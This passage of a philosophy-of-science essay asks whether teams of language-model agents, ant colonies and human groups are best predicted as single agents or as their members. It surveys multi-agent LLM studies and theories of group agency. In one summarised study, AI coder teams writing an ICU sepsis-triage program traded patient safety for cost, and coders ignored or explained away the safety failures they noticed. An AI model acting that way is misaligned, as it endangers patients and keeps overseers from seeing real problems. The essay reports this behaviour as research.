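Baumann and Starnini say they expected this agreement, because their agents have no memory and respond only to the post and the two numbers. Their failed predictions are more informative. A model that uses only the fraction of contacts who have shared treats 2 out of 10 like 20 out of 100, but the real agents shared at most 1% of the time in the first case and between 20% and 94% of the time in the second, depending on the post. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, averaging over this difference made the predicted reach wrong by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points. A component-level model can therefore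 predict worse than an agent-level one because its builder left out something the members respond to.

Members may also behave differently in a larger team. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), a team succeeds only if every member's final action is correct. With one language model, members of teams of ten were right 96% of the time. If their errors were independent, the teams would succeed in 0.96¹⁰ = 66.5% of trials, and they succeeded in 68.9%. This match supports the assumption of independence, but because the 96% came from the same teams of ten, it does not test whether accuracy measured in teams of one size predicts success in teams of another. With another model, Muse Spark 1.1, each member's accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower in teams of ten than in pairs, so a prediction of the larger teams' success based on accuracy in pairs would have been far too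 high.

### Predicting a team from one agent

For a team of identical models, a simple agent-level prediction is that the team will do what one copy would do if given the whole task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about this prediction. In one of its tasks, the AI must write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions are to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

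Srinivasan and colleagues compared how a lone agent and a team resolved a conflict between two goals for a program, which were to catch 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program can meet both goals on the test set, which has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The budget is enough to treat only 14. The team had a manager, who divided up the work, and eight coders, who could not message each other.

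With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was about 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. The lone agent's performance was therefore an unreliable guide to the team's, and the size of the gap on one task did not indicate its size on another.

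Srinivasan and colleagues brought the teams back into the lone agents' range by changing who was responsible for safety. The manager wrote a safety specification and put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file. The two stated goals and the underlying model stayed the same. This result counts against explaining the team's behaviour as that of one agent that cares more about money than the lone agent does. Such a model has no variable for which member is responsible, just as the unitary model of the family has none for which spouse receives the money. The evidence is a little weaker than that from a transfer of income, because the safety specification also nudged agents towards caution.

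The transcripts suggest an explanation in how individual agents behaved. Coders tended to stay within their assigned modules, were less likely than a lone agent to check the finished system for safety failures, and often ignored or explained away the problems they did see. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably fix it.

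### Measuring whether members act together

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for signs that a group is integrated, without first modeling the group's goal. He used a guessing game in which ten copies of GPT-4.1 each name a whole number in every round, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The players cannot send messages or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total overshoots and swings back, so they need to react differently.

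Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three randomised conditions. In the first, players received only the instructions for the game. In the second, each player also received a persona, with details such as a name, occupation and personality. In the third, players received personas and an instruction to think about what the other players might do.

He then measured *synergy*, which is information about what happens next that members provide jointly but not separately. A staircase light with a switch at each end is a simple example. The position of one switch tells you nothing about whether the light is on, but the positions of both tell you exactly. One of Riedl's measures looks for synergy between pairs of players. Another covers the whole group:

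S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X_k now; V next)

V is the group's error, X_k is how far player k's guess is from an equal share of the target, and the sum runs over all players. I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's present error provides more information about its next error than the total obtained by taking each player's X_k separately and adding the amounts.

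Both measures were above chance in all three conditions, but for the whole-group measure this result depends on pooling many groups. Although Riedl's combined test gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, which is fewer than expected by chance. The measure is therefore poor at identifying which groups are integrated.

Three players' guesses, taken together, predicted the group's next error only when players had been told to think about the others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 0.97 for plain instructions and 0.85 for personas alone). Players in that condition also differed from one another more consistently, but their groups were not significantly more successful. Neither synergy nor *redundancy* (information that several players share) predicted success by itself. Groups with more of both did better, and Riedl estimates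 that each increased the benefit of the other by 27% on the log-odds scale. His estimate of how much the instruction to think about others helped by raising synergy was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

Synergy is good evidence of integration, but it doesn't predict that a group will still reach its goal after a disturbance. The staircase light has as much synergy as two switches can have, but it stays off if somebody cuts the wire. A team of couriers who all know every route may have little synergy and still cope easily with losing one of them. Information that exists only in a combination of members may even disappear when one of them leaves.

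None of Riedl's conditions changed the players or the target during a game, but an experimenter could. Suppose that, over several targets, some players start doing most of the adjusting while the others keep repeating the same number. The experimenter then freezes the guesses of the players who adjust. A component-level model with fixed roles predicts that the error will remain, while an agent-level model predicts that the other players will start adjusting.

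### Predictions for unseen language models

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a team's performance from its structure. They began with 180 combinations of language model, structure and benchmark, and later extended this to 260. The five structures were a single agent, independent agents whose answers are combined, a team with a central coordinator, a team of peers who debate, and a hybrid of the last two. All had the same tools and a matched computing budget.

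The best structure depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for single agents. On crafting items in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, teams of independent agents succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for single agents.

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts success from the language model's general capability, the numbers of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as messages per turn and duplicated work. On held-out configurations, it explained 37.3% of the variation in success. A simpler version with only capability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36.0%, so the coordination measures added very little. This is not surprising, because they gave each coordination measure one fixed value per structure. The number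 of messages per turn, for instance, added no information beyond the name of the structure.

The regression did better at choosing between structures, picking the best one in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model that used only capability. In the extended study, the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, although *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes the 87% as covering "unseen tasks". When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, they found success rates on it hard to predict.

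A stricter test used three newer language models on the web-browsing benchmark. All three have the same capability score, so the regression made the same predictions for each:

| Structure | Predicted success | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent agents | 41.3% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Central coordinator | 48.0% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
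| Debating peers | 49.6% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56.0% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The regression always predicted that the hybrid would perform best, but the hybrid never did. The predictions were off by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Guessing 45% for all fifteen results, roughly the average success rate in the original configurations, would have given an average error of about 5 points.

A much simpler rule from Kim and colleagues did better. They found that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule was right for 15 of 16 pairings of a language model with one of the two benchmarks they had added, although their final regression also used those data. A later version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes it as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

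The test on newer models checks whether the regression transfers to them, but nobody predicted the same fifteen results by treating the team as one agent with a goal and abilities, so the two approaches can't be compared. The regression also predicts only average success, not how a team will respond when something goes wrong.

### Teams with failed or unreliable members

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) deliberately included a failed member. Seven different language models discussed a project, such as planning a food-delivery app, in a group chat. An eighth, DeepSeek R1, posted an error notice on every turn because the company hosting the models no longer offered it. Nobody had given the others roles or told them what to do about a failure.

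In 21 baseline runs, the other models responded to DeepSeek's failure 13 times, all in the same 6 runs. Eight of these responses only noted that DeepSeek was missing. In two responses, another model took over its work, and in the other three, a model reassigned it. El Kandoussi calls this "a degree of built-in fault tolerance", but the evidence is weak. The models did not respond in 15 of the 21 runs, and he did not measure the quality of the plans. Since DeepSeek never worked in any run, the team also had no earlier level of performance to restore.

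Wrong answers are harder to notice than error messages. In one set of trials in *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026), a controller could tell teams of three to reconsider their answers. Teams sometimes began with a majority for the wrong answer, and they recovered in 49 of 172 such cases (28.5%). Reconsidering also led teams from a correct start to a wrong answer in 23 cases. A team may fail to recover because an agent doesn't realise that a colleague's message is faulty, or because it diagnoses the fault correctly but can't repair it. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) separates such causes by giving an agent increasingly specific hints. An agent-level model needs information about these causes to estimate the team's ability.

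Teams with built-in checks can do much better. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues recovered up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents by letting agents challenge each other's work and adding an inspector. *MA-Mesh* (2026) describes a system in which a central "meta-agent" creates replacements for agents that the experimenters terminate at random. As with the robots that remove failed neighbours, we can predict these recoveries just as well from the designers' rules as from the goal.

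*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of language models that organised themselves freely. The teams tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views, which made them more robust to members who were trying to mislead them. But they also did up to 41.1% worse than their best member on machine-learning benchmarks, and teams fell short of that member even when told who it was. An agent-level model in which the team wants the right answer predicts that it will resist bad advice and follow its expert. The rule "move towards the average view" predicts that it will resist a few bad members but hold back its expert, which is what happened. The agent-level model could account for this result only if its modeller had said beforehand that the team was poor at using expertise.

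### Better members or a better structure

In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) compared two ways to respond when a team fails, which are to replace its members with more capable ones or to change how they share information. Han uses *institution* to mean the rules that determine who sees what, which reports count, how the team updates its shared record, and how the final decision-maker sees that record.

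In one task, there are 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, and no worker has enough cards to find the answer alone. Han's institution divided the cards among four workers, checked each worker's record against the card, and put all the records in one table. With a language model of 8 billion parameters, this team was right every time. A model with 70 billion parameters, given the same cards and the same number of calls but no shared table, was right 42% of the time. The small model's advantage depended on the clues reaching the table. When three workers had only two cards each, the small model's team was right 26% of the time.

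Han also tested what happens when invalid records enter the common pool. A team that checked the records was right every time, while agents that reasoned repeatedly over the same pool were always wrong. To check whether the extra steps alone explained the result, Han kept the workflow but broke the signal it depended on. In one such comparison, checking only the format of a report instead of its content lowered the team's accuracy by 50 points.

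Structure did not always help. In a task where later observations replace earlier ones, keeping a shared record gave gains of 15, 15 and 30 points with three models, and only the 30-point gain was clearly above zero. Han also reports that an institution loses its advantage when a stronger model can do the same work directly.

An agent-level model is difficult to apply because the modeller must decide what the team can detect. If the modeller assumes that the team knows every clue any member has seen, they will predict success, and they will be wrong when the members never combine their clues. The modeller can predict this failure by examining how clues pass between members, but that requires a component-level model to work out what the supposed agent knows.

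### Prompts, shared models, familiar obstacles and strong members

One problem with testing language-model teams, which doesn't arise with ants, is that the experimenter usually writes the goal in every member's prompt. If the team finds another way after a failure, each member may just be following its own instructions. El Kandoussi saw no compensation when the system prompt was empty, but saw some when it omitted only the list of other members. The empty prompt removed several things at once, so this result doesn't show which of them mattered.

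A better control would keep each member's job the same and vary only who knows the overall goal. In a team of delivery agents, the prompts could state that the box must reach the laboratory to every member, to only one, or to none. If the team reroutes the box equally well in all three versions, stating the goal in the prompt doesn't explain the rerouting. If it does so only when every member knows the goal, a group-level model would have to predict the team's behavior better than a component-level model of separate agents who have all received the same order.

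Members that run the same model may also agree without coordinating. Two copies that have never exchanged a message may both choose the new bridge because they reason in the same way. They also tend to make the same mistakes. One test in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) used the cooperative card game Hanabi and found that three copies of one model were worth only 1.08 to 1.51 independent observers. Giving half the copies different labels for the game's conventions did not make their errors independent.

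Experimenters can control for this by building some teams from different developers' models and by disrupting communication between members. For example, they could replace each message with one from another run in which a different road was closed. If the members still all choose the right detour, their agreement does not come from communication.

An obstacle that is new to the experiment may be familiar from the training data. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes controls for this, although it tests one agent and not a team. The researchers reflected and rotated its grids, and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. This suggests that the agent had not just memorised particular layouts. When they removed a locked door but left its key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17%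 of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The agent may have learned this habit in training, since many games require players to collect keys.

To test teams, experimenters could invent obstacles with unfamiliar rules, including some where the usual remedy makes things worse. A team pursuing the goal should avoid that remedy if its members have had a chance to learn the rules, while a team that only recognises the kind of problem should still apply it.

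Finally, one capable member may do all the replanning while the rest carry out its orders. A first check is whether the team can do anything one agent could not. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose dividing the team's performance by the best a single agent can achieve with the same total budget. A ratio above 1 means the team gains from collaboration. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) proposes two harder tests for a team with the same budget as n independent agents. The team should first beat the agents' majority vote, then a score that counts the agents as successful whenever any one of them is right. A team that passes the second test must be doing more than selecting its best member's answer.

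These ratios measure performance, so they can't show who made the plan. To find out, an experimenter could replace each member in turn with a simpler one that only follows instructions, then close a route. If the team fails to recover only when one particular member is replaced, a model of that member probably explains the recovery. The experimenter could also divide the information about the new route among several members, as Han did with the clue cards, so that no member could replan alone.

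## What does a pass or a failure show about collective agency?

A fair comparison can end in four ways: only the agent-level model predicts the results well, only the component-level model does, both do, or neither does. To count as predicting well, a model has to beat a simple guess, such as a coin toss. Beating its rival is not enough, because the rival may be very poor.

If only the agent-level model predicted well, that would show that attributing a goal to the group captures something the component-level model misses. It would not rule out a better component-level model, or show whether one capable member was doing all the planning. None of the experiments described so far has clearly produced this result. The ant labyrinths came closest, but nobody tested a model of individual ants there.

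Sometimes only the component-level model predicts well, as with Zhang and colleagues' self-sorting numbers when more than one cell was immovable. This result shows only that the group isn't an agent with the particular goal and abilities tested. The group may still have a different goal, or part of it may be an agent, as when two hunters corner a stag while the third chases a hare.

When both models predict well, the experimenter has usually not yet found a change that would make their predictions differ. Sometimes no such change exists among those under study. For the actor and critic, Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the one-agent model gives the right answer however the probabilities of states and rewards change. Accuracy then gives no reason to prefer either model, and philosophers disagree most about this case.

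*Neither model predicts well.* When neighbours could move the frozen cells, Zhang and colleagues found more errors than either model could explain. Until someone finds out why, the result is not evidence for or against agency.

### What else might a group need?

According to Strohmaier (2020), two theories dominate the debate about group agency. Interpretationists say a group is an agent if we can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as one. Functionalists say it must have states that play the roles of beliefs and desires.

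Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains how a successful interpretation can describe something real. He prints rectangles of 900 dots, each showing five black bars with some dots changed at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Sending "five bars" and a list of exceptions may take fewer. For him, a pattern is real if some description is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if nobody has found it. By a standard formula from information theory, if a fraction p of the dots is wrong, the exceptions take about

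900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits. That is 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 when 25% are. At 50% it reaches 900, and the pattern has gone. A pattern can therefore be real even if a quarter of the predictions based on it are wrong.

Beliefs and goals are patterns of this kind in what people do. Two observers can both profit by betting on different patterns in the same behaviour, a simple one that gives many wrong predictions and a complicated one that gives few. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much errors matter and how hard the predictions are to work out. An agent-level model could then describe something real about a group even if another model were more accurate.

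Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, defends the view that certain groups are literally agents with beliefs and intentions. In *Interpreting Organizations*, she holds that something is such an agent if and only if it is interpretable, which takes more than being predictable. An agent must have a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and which carries authority and responsibility, and she argues that organisations have one. An ant colony that always got its food home would be easy to predict, but its success would not show that it deliberated.

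Christian List and Philip Pettit start from what an agent's states do. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that they require an agent to have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process these states and act on them. They think companies, trade unions, governments and churches can meet these conditions. Their view does not require a group to have a mind that exists apart from its members, and List says in *Group agency and social ontology* that group agency has "individualistic" foundations.

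An experimenter can look for a belief-like state in a group by changing that state while leaving the world as it is. Suppose the couriers keep a shared board listing closed roads. If the experimenter lists an open road as closed and the riders avoid it, the board functions partly as a belief. Riders in another team might have no board and turn aside when they reach a barrier. Both teams could pass a test with a real closure, but only the first has a shared state that the experimenter can make false.

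Such states may be hard to find. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task, and suggest that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded. The evidence for this is weak, because the networks only sorted points into classes, which hardly counts as pursuing a goal, and another way of reading the weights might have worked.

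Some accounts set further conditions for group agency. Pettit (2023) lists five elements: purposive flexibility, individual acquiescence, authorising a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. Blocking roads and removing members mainly test purposive flexibility, so a swarm of robots could get round every obstacle without being able to make a commitment to anybody.

Jan Kulveit approaches the question from AI safety in *Hierarchical Agency*. He says he has no satisfactory answer to what makes a collection of agents one larger agent, but that we can ask empirically whether it makes sense to model the collection as one. He focuses on systems where it is useful to treat both the group and its members as agents, such as a company and its employees. He wants a mathematical theory that represents groups and members in the same way, so that it can describe conflicts between them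 or a group gaining agency while its members lose it. If modeling the group as an agent and modeling its members as agents both predict such a system well, we would not have to choose between them.

### Do the members already explain everything?

Rupert disagrees in *Against Group Cognitive States*. He argues that if groups have mental states, those states must help to explain something. Suppose Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system and hires Sally. Committee members voted to hire her, and somebody sent her a letter. Once we know what these people thought and did, an intention belonging to Microsoft itself explains nothing more. The sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" may still be true, just as it can be true that the average American family has 3.14 members although no actual family does.

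Rupert applies the same argument to animals looking for food. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, roughly 80% of the animals go to the first. We could say that the group aims to use the food efficiently. But a single great tit already divides its visits between sites in proportion to the food it has found at each. If a hundred tits each do this, their combined visits produce the group's distribution. Both explanations predict the result, and Rupert thinks we should keep only the one about individual birds.

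One objection is that this would eliminate individual minds too, since neurons could in principle explain everything a person does. Rupert first replies that people have first-person evidence of their own mental states, though he puts little weight on this. He also replies that psychology describes patterns we cannot state naturally in terms of neurons, because many different physical arrangements can produce the same mental state. In Microsoft's case, the beliefs and intentions of its staff already explain what the company does, so adding an intention of the company's own, which is the same kind of state, would be redundant.

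This is a good argument about Microsoft, but it is weaker for groups whose members have no beliefs or intentions, such as the one-line programs in Gode and Sunder's market. If a group of such programs pursued a goal, explaining its behavior by its members would differ in kind from explaining it by the goal, just as explaining a person's behavior by neurons differs from explaining it by the person's goals. Rupert's second reply would then not apply. The group would still need to show a pattern that is awkward to describe in terms of its members' rules. The self-sorting numbers show no such pattern, since their errors follow from the rule with a few lines of arithmetic.

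Rupert argues that supporters of group minds have not yet met the burden of proof, but he does not claim to have ruled group minds out. In *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019), he returns to the question of what evidence would meet that burden.

### A complete simulation of the members

Suppose somebody builds a complete simulation of the couriers, including every rider's memories, habits and fatigue. It would give each possible result its true probability. Any other model, including one that treats the couriers as a single agent, can at best match its predictions on average, because the expected logarithm of the probability given to the actual result is highest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

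The agent-level model can predict more accurately than the component-level model only by luck or because the component-level model is incomplete, so accuracy alone can never show that a group is an agent.

The argument applies just as well to a person and a complete simulation of her neurons, or to a computer playing chess. Dennett discusses the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell turns on or off depending on how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, somebody could arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. Anyone could then predict everything perfectly from the rule for the cells, but only by following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who recognises the chess game can work out the likely next move in her head, with some risk of error. Dennett accepts that lower-level predictions are more accurate, but says they usually require far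 too much computation. A defender of the group agent has to show that the agent-level model has some advantage of this kind, and that this advantage tells us something about the group.

The agent-level model may have the advantage of needing less information. Suppose it takes 200 bits to write down and predicts that every box will arrive, which is wrong one time in ten. By the formula for the dots, recording its errors takes about 0.47 bits per delivery. Suppose a simulation makes no errors but takes 5,000 bits to write down.

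| Deliveries | Plain list of results | Agent-level model and its errors | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 669 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 20,000 | 20,000 bits | 9,580 bits | 5,000 bits |

The agent-level model requires less information than the simulation until about 10,200 deliveries. After that, correcting its errors takes more information than the simulation's extra detail. But the simulation also needs new information each day, such as who is tired and who has a puncture. If that takes four bits per delivery, the simulation requires more information in total however many deliveries there are. Whether the agent-level model saves information therefore depends on how much we have to find out about the members to avoid its errors.

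Even if an agent-level model is much shorter than a model of the members, that would not show that the group has a goal, since temperature and pressure summarise a gas just as briefly. The rule "nine boxes in ten arrive" is shorter than the agent-level model and fits the results in the table just as well. Attributing a goal to the group is useful only if it predicts *which* boxes will fail to arrive when roads close or the laboratory moves. An agent-level model therefore has to outperform other simple models of the whole group, as well as models of its members.

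A second possible advantage of the agent-level model is that it keeps working when the members change. A simulation of four particular riders is out of date once two of them leave. Gode and Sunder's market stayed efficient when one-line programs replaced the students, and crazy ants and weaver ants both get large prey home, although the two species follow different rules. Rupert accepts a similar argument for individual psychology, where many different physical arrangements can produce the same mental state.

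In the market, however, the auction stayed the same, and its rules explain much of the efficiency without reference to a goal. A team of couriers may also keep its goal only because each new rider is told to deliver boxes. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to change the members and the rules at different times, and recruit some members who had not been given the group's goal. If the results persist with new members but not with new rules, the rules are the better explanation.

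The third is that an agent-level model can cover many cases with one prediction. If a district has 20 roads, each open or closed, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and the simulation has to run each one separately. The agent-level model predicts that the box will arrive whenever there is an open route that the riders can find. Jørgensen and colleagues similarly suggest using one-agent models when simulating a new intervention on the members is impossible or would take too long. They add that such models may help with abstract questions, such as how one country would react if another adopted a certain policy.

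Someone sceptical of the agent-level model could instead run the simulation a million times and summarise the results. But the summary would contain the same generalisation, that whether the group arrives depends on whether there is a route it can find, and hardly at all on which route it is. The agent-level model would therefore have described a real regularity in the simulation's results.

Dennett thinks such regularities are causal. His example is a restaurant sign offering a free lunch. The sign's meaning to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than the sign's colour or lettering does, so the same sign should draw more people in New York than in Tokyo.

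An experimenter could look for a similar regularity in the couriers by telling a different rider each time that the laboratory had moved, sometimes by phone and sometimes by note. If the box goes to the new address regardless of which rider hears the news or how, the team's response depends on the content of the news rather than on who received it. If the team redirects the box only when one particular rider hears the news, a component-level model explains the result better. This third advantage is the most useful of the three because it leads to a test of how the group works, as well as making the modeller's work easier.

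A sceptic like Rupert could still explain a positive result by saying that the riders pass on messages. The experiment would show that a group-level description was correct for these changes, but not that the team had a mind in addition to its members' minds.

### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that an observer must decide four things before judging whether something is an agent: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use to work out where its actions come from, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting.

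Whether the couriers pass can depend on who counts as part of the system. If a rider does not turn up and the clinic's receptionist phones a replacement, the system has compensated for a missing member by itself if it includes the receptionist, but has relied on outside help if it is only the riders. The result can depend as much on what "adapting" means. A rider who turns left at every barrier changes her route when a road closes, but she follows the same rule throughout.

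Rajcic and Søgaard take a similar view of measures of goal-directedness, and *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) goes further. According to this essay, behaviour is goal-directed only if we define our variables in a way that creates goals. It also treats attributing agency as a compromise between keeping a description short and limiting the errors that result.

Once the modellers have fixed the boundary, the goal, the variables and the perturbations, anyone can check which model predicts better, so the result of a test is not a matter of opinion. Similarly, a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but everyone who chooses the ground should get the same answer. Because the result of a test depends on the modellers' choices, a report that a group "is an agent" should also state which choices led to that result.

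Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. They point out that we could say a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of keeping the room at 20°. But attributing this goal to the thermostat doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from knowing it is stuck at 20°, so we have a reason to reject the goal. They themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice of frame, though they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible. Their argument is philosophical, and they give no formal proof.

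Predictive success may not always settle which goals to attribute to a group. Dennett allows that two interpretations of one person could both be reliable in the long run but give different predictions in crucial cases, with no deeper fact to make one of them correct. The same could be true of a group. Two modellers might attribute different goals to a company, predict its behaviour equally well overall, and disagree about whether it would close a factory. If the factory closes, the modeller who expected that was right in this case, but the other may predict the next case better.

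### When can a failed prediction be excused?

Agents fail all the time. A hungry man may be unable to open a tin, look for it in the wrong cupboard, or decide to go to bed instead. A failed prediction therefore does not show that a group has no goal. It counts against a particular combination of goal, beliefs and abilities, and a defender can try to save the goal by changing one of the others. Each of these excuses leads to further predictions:

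| Excuse for a box that did not arrive | What else should happen if the excuse is true |
|---|---|
| The riders could not find the detour | They deliver the box when somebody gives them a map |
| The riders had the wrong address | They take the box to that address, and redirect it when somebody corrects them |
| The riders no longer wanted to deliver it | Maps and corrections make no difference, and the riders work round obstacles to do something else |

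An excuse that passes such a test improves the agent-level model. If the excuse fails, the model's defender can invent another, but the excuses soon become absurd. Dennett imagines somebody insisting that a woman who fired a gun did not believe it was loaded, because she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil. He thinks an interpretation can survive some wrong predictions, even important ones, if it is reliable over the long run. Its defenders cannot save it by treating every wrong prediction as a special case.

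The modeller can limit excuses by including them in the model beforehand. Suppose the riders deliver with probability 0.95 when nothing is wrong, and 0.10 when they are confused, unable or unwilling. If something is wrong in a fraction e of trials, the overall probability of delivery is

P = 0.95 × (1 − e) + 0.10 × e

With e at 0.1, P is 0.865. If the box then fails to arrive in 10 of 20 independent trials, that is strong evidence against the model, which gives 10 or more failures a probability of only about 1 in 10,000. The modeller could raise e to 0.5 afterwards, but P would then be 0.525, so the model would predict little better than a coin toss. The claim that the team is an agent becomes untestable if the modeller can keep raising e or decide after each trial whether something was wrong.

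A commenter on Kulveit's post describes behaviour that we could not attribute to a collective goal, even one chosen afterwards. Two players can each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose to toss. Each may have a good reason. For example, a player who wants the two results to differ, and expects the other to copy any definite choice, does best by tossing. But no goal for the pair makes tossing both coins the single best choice. However we score the four possible results, their average cannot be higher than the best score, so the pair could have done at least as well by choosing the best result directly. The commenter concludes that the players have individual intent but no collective intent.

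This conclusion depends on requiring the group's choice to be better than every alternative. If ties are allowed, the pair's behaviour is again consistent with not caring about the result, as any other behaviour would be.

Some excuses for a failed prediction also replace a model of the group as one agent with a model of its members. An example is saying that a couple's goal depends on which spouse receives the family benefits. Losing members can be a fair excuse. For example, a team of ants with fewer scouts detects openings only at a shorter distance, but the modeller has to estimate how much shorter beforehand.
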